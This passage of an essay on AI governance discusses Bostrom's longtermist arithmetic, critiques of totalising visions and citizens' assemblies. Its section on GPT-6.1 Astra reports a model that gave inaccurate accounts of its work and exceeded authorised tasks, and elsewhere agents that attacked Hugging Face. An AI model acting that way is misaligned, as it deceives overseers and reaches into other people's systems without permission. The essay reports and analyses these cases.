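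It could turn out to be the shallow success that Trippenbach and colleagues warned about. California's version has more potential to spread because it requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, and lawmakers could later extend this to other dangers.

Dugan reports that Hochul has also placed a moratorium on new data centres, which directly limits the building of AI infrastructure. The idea has support beyond New York. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described a moratorium as "going mainstream" among Democrats in Congress in July. Public pressure very plausibly contributed, but people who live near data centres often object to electricity bills, water use and noise, and can want a moratorium without believing any prediction about superintelligence.

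The companies' decisions are harder to explain. Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace within days of Coxon's resignation and public warnings. But AI agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and more than a thousand employees had already asked for the means to slow down. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, and Anthropic cited safety as its reason for delaying its next model. Public alarm may have made these decisions easier to defend to investors, but nobody has documented a petition, march or poll causing a company to withhold or delay a particular model.

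Even legislators sometimes ask AI companies to act when they could try to compel them. On 4 September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026) calling on frontier companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe. They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" capable of preventing one. The lawmakers may have chosen to ask because a state has limited power over an industry that operates across the country and abroad.

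## Objections to totalising visions of technological progress

A vision of technological progress is totalising when it claims to cover everything that matters. In such a vision, history moves in one direction, so people can only argue about speed and safety. A single measure, such as economic growth or the number of future lives, ranks every outcome, and other concerns count only as far as they affect it. Anyone who objects is assumed to be mistaken, so nobody needs to weigh their interests.

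Few stories about AI fit this description completely. Andreessen's manifesto comes close, because he claims that everything good comes from growth and treats sceptics as obstacles. Someone can consider extinction the worst possible outcome without having a totalising vision, as long as they accept that a tenant wrongly rejected by an algorithm still has a valid complaint.

A totalising vision also affects who takes part in governance. If one measure covers everything, the people who can calculate it can speak for everyone, and members of the public can do no more than find errors in the calculations.

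### The arithmetic of astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how much the world loses when advanced technology arrives later than it could. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people at any one time. If each person lives for about a century, or 3 × 10⁹ seconds, more than 10¹³ possible lives are lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed. If people could also exist as computer simulations, his estimate rises to about 10²⁹ lives per second.

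Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to call for the fastest possible progress. He reasoned that extinction would lose all of a very long future, while a delay would lose only a small part of it.

Bostrom reduces the utilitarian's whole duty to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" because he thinks a small reduction in that risk can justify a very long delay in using the galaxies' resources. Suppose people could use those resources for T years and would create the same amount of value each year. A delay of d years would lose a fraction d/T of the total, and lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by Δp would gain a fraction Δp. The two are equal when d = Δp × T. If T is a billion years and Δp is one percentage point, d is 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom puts the acceptable delay at "over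 10 million years".

A total this large outweighs every other interest. A billion years contains 10 million centuries, so even the estimate without simulations comes to 10³⁰ lives. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one part in a billion billion would then be worth 10¹² lives, over a hundred times the number of people alive today. On this reckoning, a government could justify almost any cruelty by claiming that it improves humanity's prospects by an amount too small to detect.

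Bostrom meant this conclusion only for people who want to maximise total well-being and who count possible future people equally with existing ones. He also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who live at some point. On that view, if extinction had come suddenly in 2003, six billion people would have lost about 40 years of life each. Bostrom compared this loss with poverty, hunger and disease, and called preventing extinction a "very important but not completely dominating concern".

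He added that if people alive now have even a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy an immensely better future, someone with the person-affecting view has a reason to want faster progress, because people die of old age while they wait. Whether to maximise safety or give up some of it for speed therefore depends partly on whether we owe anything to people who may never exist. Philosophers disagree about this, and technical expertise in AI does not help settle it.

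### Blueprints and local knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper criticised totalising politics long before anyone ran an AI company. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he attacked "utopian social engineering", the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rebuilding a whole society means changing many things at once.
2. When many things change at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result, so planners cannot learn from their mistakes.
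3. Such a large change hurts many people, and planners who stopped for every complaint would never finish. They therefore have to ignore or silence objectors, including those who are right.
4. Without those objectors, planners lose their best chance of finding out what has gone wrong.

Popper preferred "piecemeal" engineering, which means tackling one pressing evil at a time, checking the result and adjusting. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted political institutions to have the critical spirit of natural science. Gladish's *The Society Most Conducive to Problem Solving* quotes Bryan Magee's summary of what this requires, including "the genuine possibility of change in the light of criticism", which a consultation would lack if its organisers had already made up their minds.

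AI companies can answer that they have no blueprint. OpenAI releases models gradually, watches what people do with them and makes changes, which sounds like piecemeal engineering. But when millions of people start using a new model in the same month, schools, offices and newsrooms change together, and it is hard to tell what caused what. OpenAI also decides which complaints to act on.

Extinction is a more serious difficulty for Popper, because people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Still, he thought politics should fight the worst evils before pursuing the greatest happiness, and preventing extinction fits that aim. A Popperian could support a halt to the most dangerous AI research without accepting any plan for humanity's long-term future.

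In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott gave another explanation of why grand plans fail. Officials who govern from a distance need simple categories and counts, which leave out much of what local people know. These simplifications do the most damage when a state can remake the world to match them and the people affected are too weak to resist.

One of Scott's examples is German forestry. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, because its timber was easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees did well, but the next did noticeably worse because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and insects that kept the soil fertile.

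Safety measurements can leave things out in the same way. A toxicity filter may score well on a benchmark while blocking speakers of African American English, who will probably notice the problem before its designers do. But Scott was writing about governments that imposed their plans by force, whereas a benchmark affects people only when somebody uses it to make a decision. His argument also relies on people having local knowledge, and nobody has local knowledge of a superintelligent machine taking over.

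Large plans can also succeed. Governments eradicated smallpox through a worldwide campaign with a single aim. It worked partly because health workers in eastern Nigeria, short of vaccine in 1966, found that they could stop an outbreak by vaccinating the people around each case. The campaign's leaders were willing to change their methods when local workers found a better one.

### One morality for everyone

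In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticised their own field, the study of existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They called the field's most influential framework the "techno-utopian approach" and identified three beliefs behind it. Transhumanists see value in using technology to move beyond present human limits. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, the best choice is the one with the best effects on the far future.

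They first argue that few people hold all three beliefs, that researchers who do are gaining influence over policy, and that letting one unusual moral view guide decisions for everyone is risky. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists (people, including utilitarians, who judge acts by their results). In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male.

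The survey of philosophers is weaker evidence than it seems, because no moral theory had majority support in it, so any single theory would count as unrepresentative. Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unpopular view may be true. Their argument is that people who cannot be sure which moral view is right should be careful about basing decisions for everybody on just one.

Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would want to know which of these outcomes an expert meant by "existential catastrophe" before they gave up any freedom to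 prevent it.

Cremer and Kemp's second argument is that fear of extinction, the greatest threat of all, may be used to justify the most extreme emergency powers. They call governments' habit of using such powers to reassert their authority the "Stomp Reflex". They cite research that found higher death tolls in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. But governments may take more powers when a disaster is already going badly, so this correlation doesn't show that the powers caused deaths.

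Critics are especially worried by Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers what to do if a future invention lets almost anyone destroy civilisation. It describes one possibility, a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everybody would have to wear. Bostrom was exploring what such a world would require and did not propose introducing the tags immediately. But he published the article in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, so it is reasonable to ask how a government might use it.

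Bostrom's arithmetic makes such measures harder to reject as excessive, because even a tiny probability of saving the future outweighs any ordinary downside. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises a man 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The man is almost certain that the stranger is lying, but if he decides by multiplying the reward by its probability, he should hand over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a risk should meet a minimum standard of plausibility before it receives large resources.

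They also complained that the field rarely considers stopping dangerous technology. They cited a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification as a precedent, which seems to have curtailed research. This complaint was fairer in 2021 than it is now, since MIRI wants an international off switch and tens of thousands of people have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

Defenders of the field can argue that nearly every moral view opposes extinction, which is a strong reply to the charge that the field is unrepresentative. Cremer and Kemp largely agree. They mention the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, rather than because it would prevent billions of births. Someone who believes in individual rights can also object to the killing of eight billion people without giving any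 weight to future generations.

But this reply can no longer appeal to the astronomical number of possible future people. If extinction is bad because of what it does to people who actually live, it can be compared with war, disease and oppression, which also harm them. Preventing extinction may well still come first, because eight billion deaths would be worse than any war in history. Other concerns are no longer negligible by comparison, though, and people can reasonably disagree about how much to give up for a small reduction in the risk.

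Cremer and Kemp propose separating research on how likely extinction is from arguments about which future is best, and putting proposed policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They expect diverse groups to make better decisions, and cite a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group outperforms a more uniform group of individually better problem solvers. But the model assumes that people can recognise a better solution once somebody finds it, which is much harder when they are comparing plans for avoiding an event that has never happened. The case for asking citizens is stronger on questions of value, because they know what they are willing to risk.

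### The ancestry of an idea

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a historical objection. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out as "Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, Effective Altruism, and Longtermism". Many members of these overlapping movements hope that technology will radically improve or expand intelligent life.

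Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI rests on values rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement. As a result, they argue, the movement's systems harm marginalised people and centralise power, while developers use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

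Transhumanism has at least one important historical link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

However, an idea isn't wrong just because eugenicists developed it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the statistical concept of correlation. Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, did much to make the p-value a standard tool of science. Researchers now use both men's methods to detect racial discrimination. The argument therefore depends on evidence that people who build AI today still hold eugenic attitudes. Silva and Oduro, for example, counted conference papers and found that safety papers seldom mention race, but they could not establish the reason from the count.

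The acronym also groups people who want very different things. Some effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets, some believers in the singularity want it as soon as possible, and others campaign for a ban on superintelligence. Shared members and intellectual origins do not make each movement responsible for what the others believe.

Gebru and Torres' practical recommendation doesn't depend on this history. They want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. An engineer can test a system that reads X-rays against a large set of X-rays, but nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do. This is a sensible reason to prefer narrow systems when they are good enough for the task.

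But narrow systems can be dangerous too. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. A defined task makes a system easier to test, but someone still has to decide who may use it and for what.

### AI as destiny

In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that powerful people manufacture the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. Like the sociologists of expectations, he thinks such predictions help fulfil themselves, and he points out that other kinds of AI research lose out in the process. He adds that people who believe extinction is at stake come to see public deliberation as "a luxury we cannot afford".

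*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes a logical mistake in which people start from the speculative assumption that AGI may arrive and end up treating its arrival as a fact that policy has to accommodate, although governments could promote or avoid it. People then discuss how to align the AGI that is supposedly coming instead of which AI systems they want.

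Loi and colleagues also think that numbers can obscure how little is known. A probability of AGI by 2030 comes from expert opinion rather than from repeated trials, as with coin tosses. Dignity and justice tend to be left out of the calculation because they are harder to quantify. Indirect dangers also tend to be left out, such as human rights violations that weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a threat to everyone. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that empirical research is needed to establish how common this bias is.

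People who expect rapid progress can reply that some of their forecasts have come true. In February 2022, the safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at about 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, put it at more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold-medal score. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but progress was faster than either man had thought likely.

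This reply weakens one of O'Sullivan's arguments. He writes that since the middle of the last century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and that the predicted date keeps moving back. That was true for a long time, but between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date in AI researchers' combined forecast moved 13 years earlier.

Accurate forecasts don't show that AI's development is inevitable. The Olympiad result happened because companies chose to spend heavily on it and governments let them. A forecaster can be right about what will happen if nobody intervenes without settling whether somebody should. Predictions about gold medals are also much easier to check than predictions about what superintelligent machines would do to society.

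O'Sullivan makes broader claims about motives. He dismisses Anthropic's emphasis on safety as "elaborate safety theatre" and concludes from the events at OpenAI in November 2023 that it was all about profit. OpenAI's board had fired Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned, after which most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The episode is good evidence that staff and a major investor could overrule the board, but weak evidence of what each of them believed. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had cancelled a release and Anthropic had delayed training on safety grounds, which would be unexpected if their emphasis on safety were pure theatre.

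Critics can have a totalising vision too. If they assume that every warning about extinction serves the powerful, they dismiss the reasons of anyone who sincerely fears it. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a related complaint about the fatalism of some critical scholars, who they think describe AI's harms as so deeply embedded in society that regulation seems futile. They find the same "critical juncture logic" in all three camps they compare, each of which sees the future as depending on one radical change.

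It is fairer to criticise each camp for recognising too few remedies than to call it fatalistic. People who warn that disaster will come unless someone acts believe it can be prevented, and DAIR thinks communities can refuse a harmful system.

That complaint only partly applies to O'Sullivan's own essay, because he describes smaller alternatives that already exist. The First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand work to give Indigenous peoples collective control over data about them. Some unions have negotiated clauses on software used to manage workers. None of this would stop a rogue superintelligence, but people can start, improve or abandon such projects without first agreeing on where history is going.

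### Governing without a destination

Oldenburg and Papyshev propose pragmatic regulation, which means judging rules by their observed consequences. Governments would keep public records of AI's harms and benefits, try out rules on a small scale, and revise them as results came in. People would have ways to complain and obtain compensation, and public forums would assess how AI was affecting them. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise the EU's AI Act for relying on risk categories that officials set in advance, since a supposedly low-risk system can do serious harm in the wrong setting.

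They deny that this would cause paralysis, since a government can act fast and still treat its decisions as provisional. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, South Korea quickly introduced contact tracing and drive-through testing, then adjusted its measures as data arrived.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's answer on catastrophic risk is weaker. They would treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test and debate, and they cite American nuclear regulation, which combines models of rare accidents with lessons from real ones such as Three Mile Island. But people survived Three Mile Island and could learn from it. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might allow no second attempt, and they leave open whether the comparison holds. MIRI would disagree with them on this point, so their proposal is incomplete without an answer.

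The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered another alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. They distinguished between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. The later stages are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, has to test a system, retrain its staff and work out who is liable. They therefore expected AI to transform society over decades and thought people could stay in control.

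They preferred resilience to nonproliferation. Resilience means helping society withstand and recover from harm, for example by improving computer security. Nonproliferation means limiting who may build or possess powerful AI. They feared that such limits would concentrate power in a few companies and make everyone depend on those companies' safeguards. Their approach gives many people a part in decisions about AI, because hospitals, schools, employers and regulators each control how they use it.

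The AI Futures Project disagreed. It had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), members of the project pointed out that many professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions, so a hospital's approval process can't slow down a doctor who consults one on her phone.

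In November 2025, people from both sides published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI had so far behaved like a normal technology but would stop being one if a very strong form of AGI arrived soon. They also agreed that companies should be more transparent and that people should not hand control of critical systems to AI. These agreements are useful because governments can act on them without first deciding whose forecast is right.

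Events in 2026 have tested the normal-technology view without settling it. High benchmark scores alone do not refute it, because it is mainly about how slowly society changes. The attack on Hugging Face is a more serious challenge to it, since Narayanan and Kapoor had hoped that existing security methods, such as restricting what a system can reach, would help keep AI under control. They could reply, perhaps correctly, that OpenAI applied those methods badly, but OpenAI had more experience with such agents than almost any hospital or school that might use them.

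### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. It had designed the model to carry out long tasks with little human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

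NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Astra was also less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described safety as a trade-off, saying it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

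Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model leaves 100 of every 1,000 tasks unfinished and exceeds its authority in one, while a newer model leaves 40 unfinished and exceeds its authority in five. Users get 60 more finished tasks, but the four additional violations may affect other people, such as a company whose computers the agent enters without permission. A test can measure both rates, but it can't determine how many violations those people should have to accept.

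OpenAI made that judgement itself, based on its own tests. The press accounts give no failure rates and no threshold that Astra missed, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was. OpenAI was under some outside pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work.

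Both alternative approaches predate the decision, so the table infers how each would have handled it.

| | What OpenAI did | Pragmatic regulation | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would decide | OpenAI | Regulators, with advice from public forums | OpenAI on release; user organisations and their regulators on each use |
| On what evidence | Internal tests | Small trials and public records of harm | Tests in each setting and reports of incidents |
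| Main benefit | A quick decision by people who know the model | Outsiders could check the decision and victims could claim compensation | A hospital or bank could set its own limits |
| Main cost | Nobody outside could check it | A trial could harm people who had not agreed to take part | One careless user could endanger everyone else |

The drawbacks in the last row are serious for a model like Astra. Piecemeal reform usually means trying something on a small scale, but even a few agents with internet access can reach a stranger's computer. It was better for OpenAI to find these faults in internal tests than in a public trial. A sensible piecemeal procedure would therefore begin with simulated systems, let outsiders run some of the tests, and give the agent real access only in stages.

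Outsiders probably would not have changed OpenAI's decision against a release, which it had already made. They might even have been more permissive than OpenAI, because the administration was determined to win the AI race. But they could have checked whether OpenAI described the faults accurately and recorded what a later version would have to do better. This matters because OpenAI will have to decide again whether to release the model. According to Asianet Newsable, it plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for future versions of GPT-6.

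Outsiders could also have asked about the model's use within the company. Cancelling a public release doesn't stop employees from running a model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal tests. People whose systems such an agent might enter have as much reason to care about internal tests as about product launches.

An outside review takes time and exposes company secrets, and a leak could help someone misuse the model. In an emergency, these drawbacks might outweigh the value of a review. But OpenAI had already postponed the benefits of the new model, so a review while it retrained Astra need not have made users wait longer.

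## Ways to give outsiders a say in safety decisions

OpenAI alone made the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but since 2023 it has asked members of the public how its models should behave. Anthropic and Meta have run similar exercises. Outsiders could also gain a say through independent evaluators, citizens' assemblies or legislatures. These approaches differ in who picks the participants, what they see, and whether anyone has to act on their conclusions.

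### What developers ask the public

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public views on AI's behaviour. The teams built prototypes, but nobody who tried them got a vote on a model. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

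Anthropic went further that year and trained a model on the public's answers. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, it asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. The vote ran on Polis, an online tool that groups people who vote alike and then identifies statements that every group supports. In simplified form, Polis scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it, which favours statements with support across groups. If 70% of each of two groups agree, the score is 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. If 95% of one group and 45% of the other agree, the average is still 70%, but the score is about 0.43.

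Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas matched those in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting model showed less bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's principles, and was about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic later chose one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, and added it to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models. Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and the model itself but without public involvement.

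OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger attempt to compare public opinion with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI selected the prompts and produced the responses.

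A model then ranked the same sets of four responses by applying the Model Spec, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing pairs of responses, random rankings would agree half the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used these disagreements to draft new rules. In one method, a model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' comments and drew conclusions from them. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want a model to pick up indirect hints of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were less willing to change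 rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy.

The reviewers had a fair reason not to copy the rankings directly, because a participant who judges one political message cannot see the effects of sending a million, each tailored to its reader. But OpenAI concedes that it never showed participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have thought the proposals reflected their wishes.

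Other exercises have reached more people. Landemore reports that in one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI. In 2022, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and it later held two smaller forums on chatbots. Participants in Meta's forums at least heard one another's arguments, unlike OpenAI's participants.

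None of these exercises covered whether a company should train a more capable model, which test result should stop a release, or how fast development should go. Participants in OpenAI's collective alignment exercise ranked chatbot answers, so *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a very large claim when it presents collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used".

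The format also limits what people can object to. Someone who thinks a company should not build a system at all can't say so by ranking four of the system's answers. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) treats dissent as a particularly valuable kind of feedback because it can challenge the assumptions behind a system.

### Evaluators and auditors

The independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would see far more than any of these participants. With access similar to an employee's, an evaluator could find out that a company had ignored a failed test or was training models faster than it disclosed. But the companies choose the evaluators, who cannot stop a release.

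Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company if the laboratories being evaluated choose them and set the thresholds. Such evaluators would be even less likely to reassure a rival government. The Chinese government, for example, has no obvious reason to trust an American nonprofit that an American company invited to evaluate it.

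Evaluators would also be checking a pace that someone else chose. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece from the campaign group Eumans, points out that Amodei would let companies in democratic countries slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. Evaluators could confirm that Anthropic was keeping within that limit even if nobody had asked Europeans, or most Americans, whether it was the right one.

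Illinois's SB 315 requires audits by law, so a developer cannot stop them because it dislikes an auditor's findings. The public also has an indirect say in the law through its elected representatives. How much an audit can reveal depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan can discover that it broke the plan, but not that the plan accepts too much risk.

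Public participation requires expert oversight, because without it citizens would have to rely on the company's word. But oversight is not a substitute for participation, because members of the public who read a damning audit of an AI model cannot vote to replace the company's directors, as shareholders can when an accountant reports that a company's books are false.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

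Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They start from the "stag hunt" in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only when he doubts that the others will stay. In their version, the stag is a shared slowdown that gives developers time to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing.

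Suppose a country values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 6 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 10p on average, so it should slow down when p is above 0.6. Inspections that raise p from 0.5 to 0.7 would change its decision from racing to slowing down without any threat of punishment.

This works only if the game is a stag hunt. If a country values racing at 12 when its rival slows down, it will race even if it is certain the rival will slow down, because 12 is more than the 10 it would get by slowing down too. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than that, since it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Trump's talk of winning the race implies the opposite. Better verification won't persuade a government that believes him to slow down, though an assembly might help a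 little by making racing more embarrassing.

Landemore and Tang think the hunters need verification and a witness they all trust. Independent evaluators could eventually do much of the verification. An assembly with no stake in either country's lead could be a more credible witness than a company or a government.

In her August essay, Landemore had set out how a worldwide deliberation on AI could work:

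1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want AI to do and what it should never do. Models condense the answers into a draft within months and show where regions disagree.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
3. Countries hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then ratifies, amends or replaces the draft.

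Landemore starts with chatbots because speed matters and ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users. This is awkward because the companies' own products would summarise what people think of the companies. She acknowledges the problem, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries. It found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and flattened moral differences. Using several models would leave a record of where their outputs differ, but a few laboratories would still control all of them.

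The final document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts do not enforce but which has gained influence over decades. A norm that needs decades is a poor way to control the pace of AI if the dangerous period is the next few years, as she fears it may be. She also suggests that countries that refuse to take part be shut out of joint safety research and denied preferential access to chips. Those penalties could work faster, but governments and companies would have to impose them.

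Choosing the members of a global assembly would also be difficult. If 100 members mirrored the world's population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. This is fair if everyone's life counts equally, but it would make an American president even less inclined to obey the assembly. Members from China also might not feel free to speak, since Chinese journalists declined even to be interviewed for Richter's research.

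Some groundwork for such a body exists. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, which would begin with climate change. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to attach citizen deliberation to the UN's yearly dialogue on AI, and in July 2026 it sent recommendations for the next dialogue.

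An assembly held early could reach a mistaken conclusion that remains influential. *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement* gives the hypothetical example of a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution mattered and climate change could wait. Governments might then have cited that conclusion for years. Landemore's plan partly addresses this risk because each stage can overrule the last, but the first draft would still influence what everyone discussed afterwards.

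### What assemblies have changed

In 2024, Taiwan held an assembly on online scam advertisements that used AI deepfakes to impersonate well-known people. According to Tang, the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, then chose a group of 447 people that statistically matched the population. Participants talked in groups of about ten, and a proposal went forward only if its author persuaded the rest of the group.

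An AI model combined the proposals from 44 online rooms. Tang reports that 85% of the members agreed with the package and the others said they could live with it. Parties across the legislature supported the idea, and in July 2024 Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify advertisers. Tang reports that impersonation advertisements had fallen by 94% within a year.

Tang was the minister responsible, so an outside evaluation would be useful. Police work and the platforms' own measures may also explain part of the fall. Still, an assembly helped produce a law within months. Its subject was easy in one respect, since hardly anyone opposes reducing scams. A proposal to delay new models would face well-funded opponents.

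Abortion in Ireland was a harder subject. In 2017, 64% of the assembly's members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and in the referendum a year later 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The two votes were on different questions, but the assembly gave politicians a good indication that the public was ready for a large change.

A similar effort in Iceland produced a draft constitution that parliament never adopted. After the country's banks collapsed in 2008, about 950 people, most of them chosen by lot, met to discuss the values a new constitution should express. A council of 25 citizens then drafted the text and invited comments online. In an October 2012 referendum, about two thirds of voters supported using the draft as the basis for a new constitution. Good design and public approval were not enough because the referendum was only advisory, which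 left the final decision to the politicians whose powers the draft would have changed.

Landemore was involved in a Connecticut assembly on property taxes, which had announced its recommendations by November 2026, according to Connecticut Public's *We don’t need politicians* (2026). The legislators' response, which is not yet known, will provide another test.

### Giving citizens something to decide

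*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* separates four tasks. Citizens can do well at stating values and acceptable risks, and at reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. Diagnosing a technical incident needs specialists, who must work quickly and sometimes in secret. Officials have to choose the emergency response, but citizens can set the limits of their authority beforehand. For a model like Astra, citizens could set the permitted rate of violations and later ask whether OpenAI had kept to it.

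Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, divides the work similarly, with the public setting values and priorities and experts putting them into practice. Rose, who has worked on governance at Meta and now works at IBM, thinks AI tools can make consultation cheaper and more representative. Besides Polis, these tools include Talk to the City and Remesh, which help organisers make sense of large numbers of comments. American experiments under way include a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish County, Washington, and panels in Utah.

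Values and implementation are harder to separate than Rose implies. An assembly may ask for a "safe" model, but someone then has to decide how many failures to allow. Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics alone cannot remove this vagueness, because people with different interests will want different things from the same system. An assembly would therefore need to see the experts' proposed threshold and be able to send it back.

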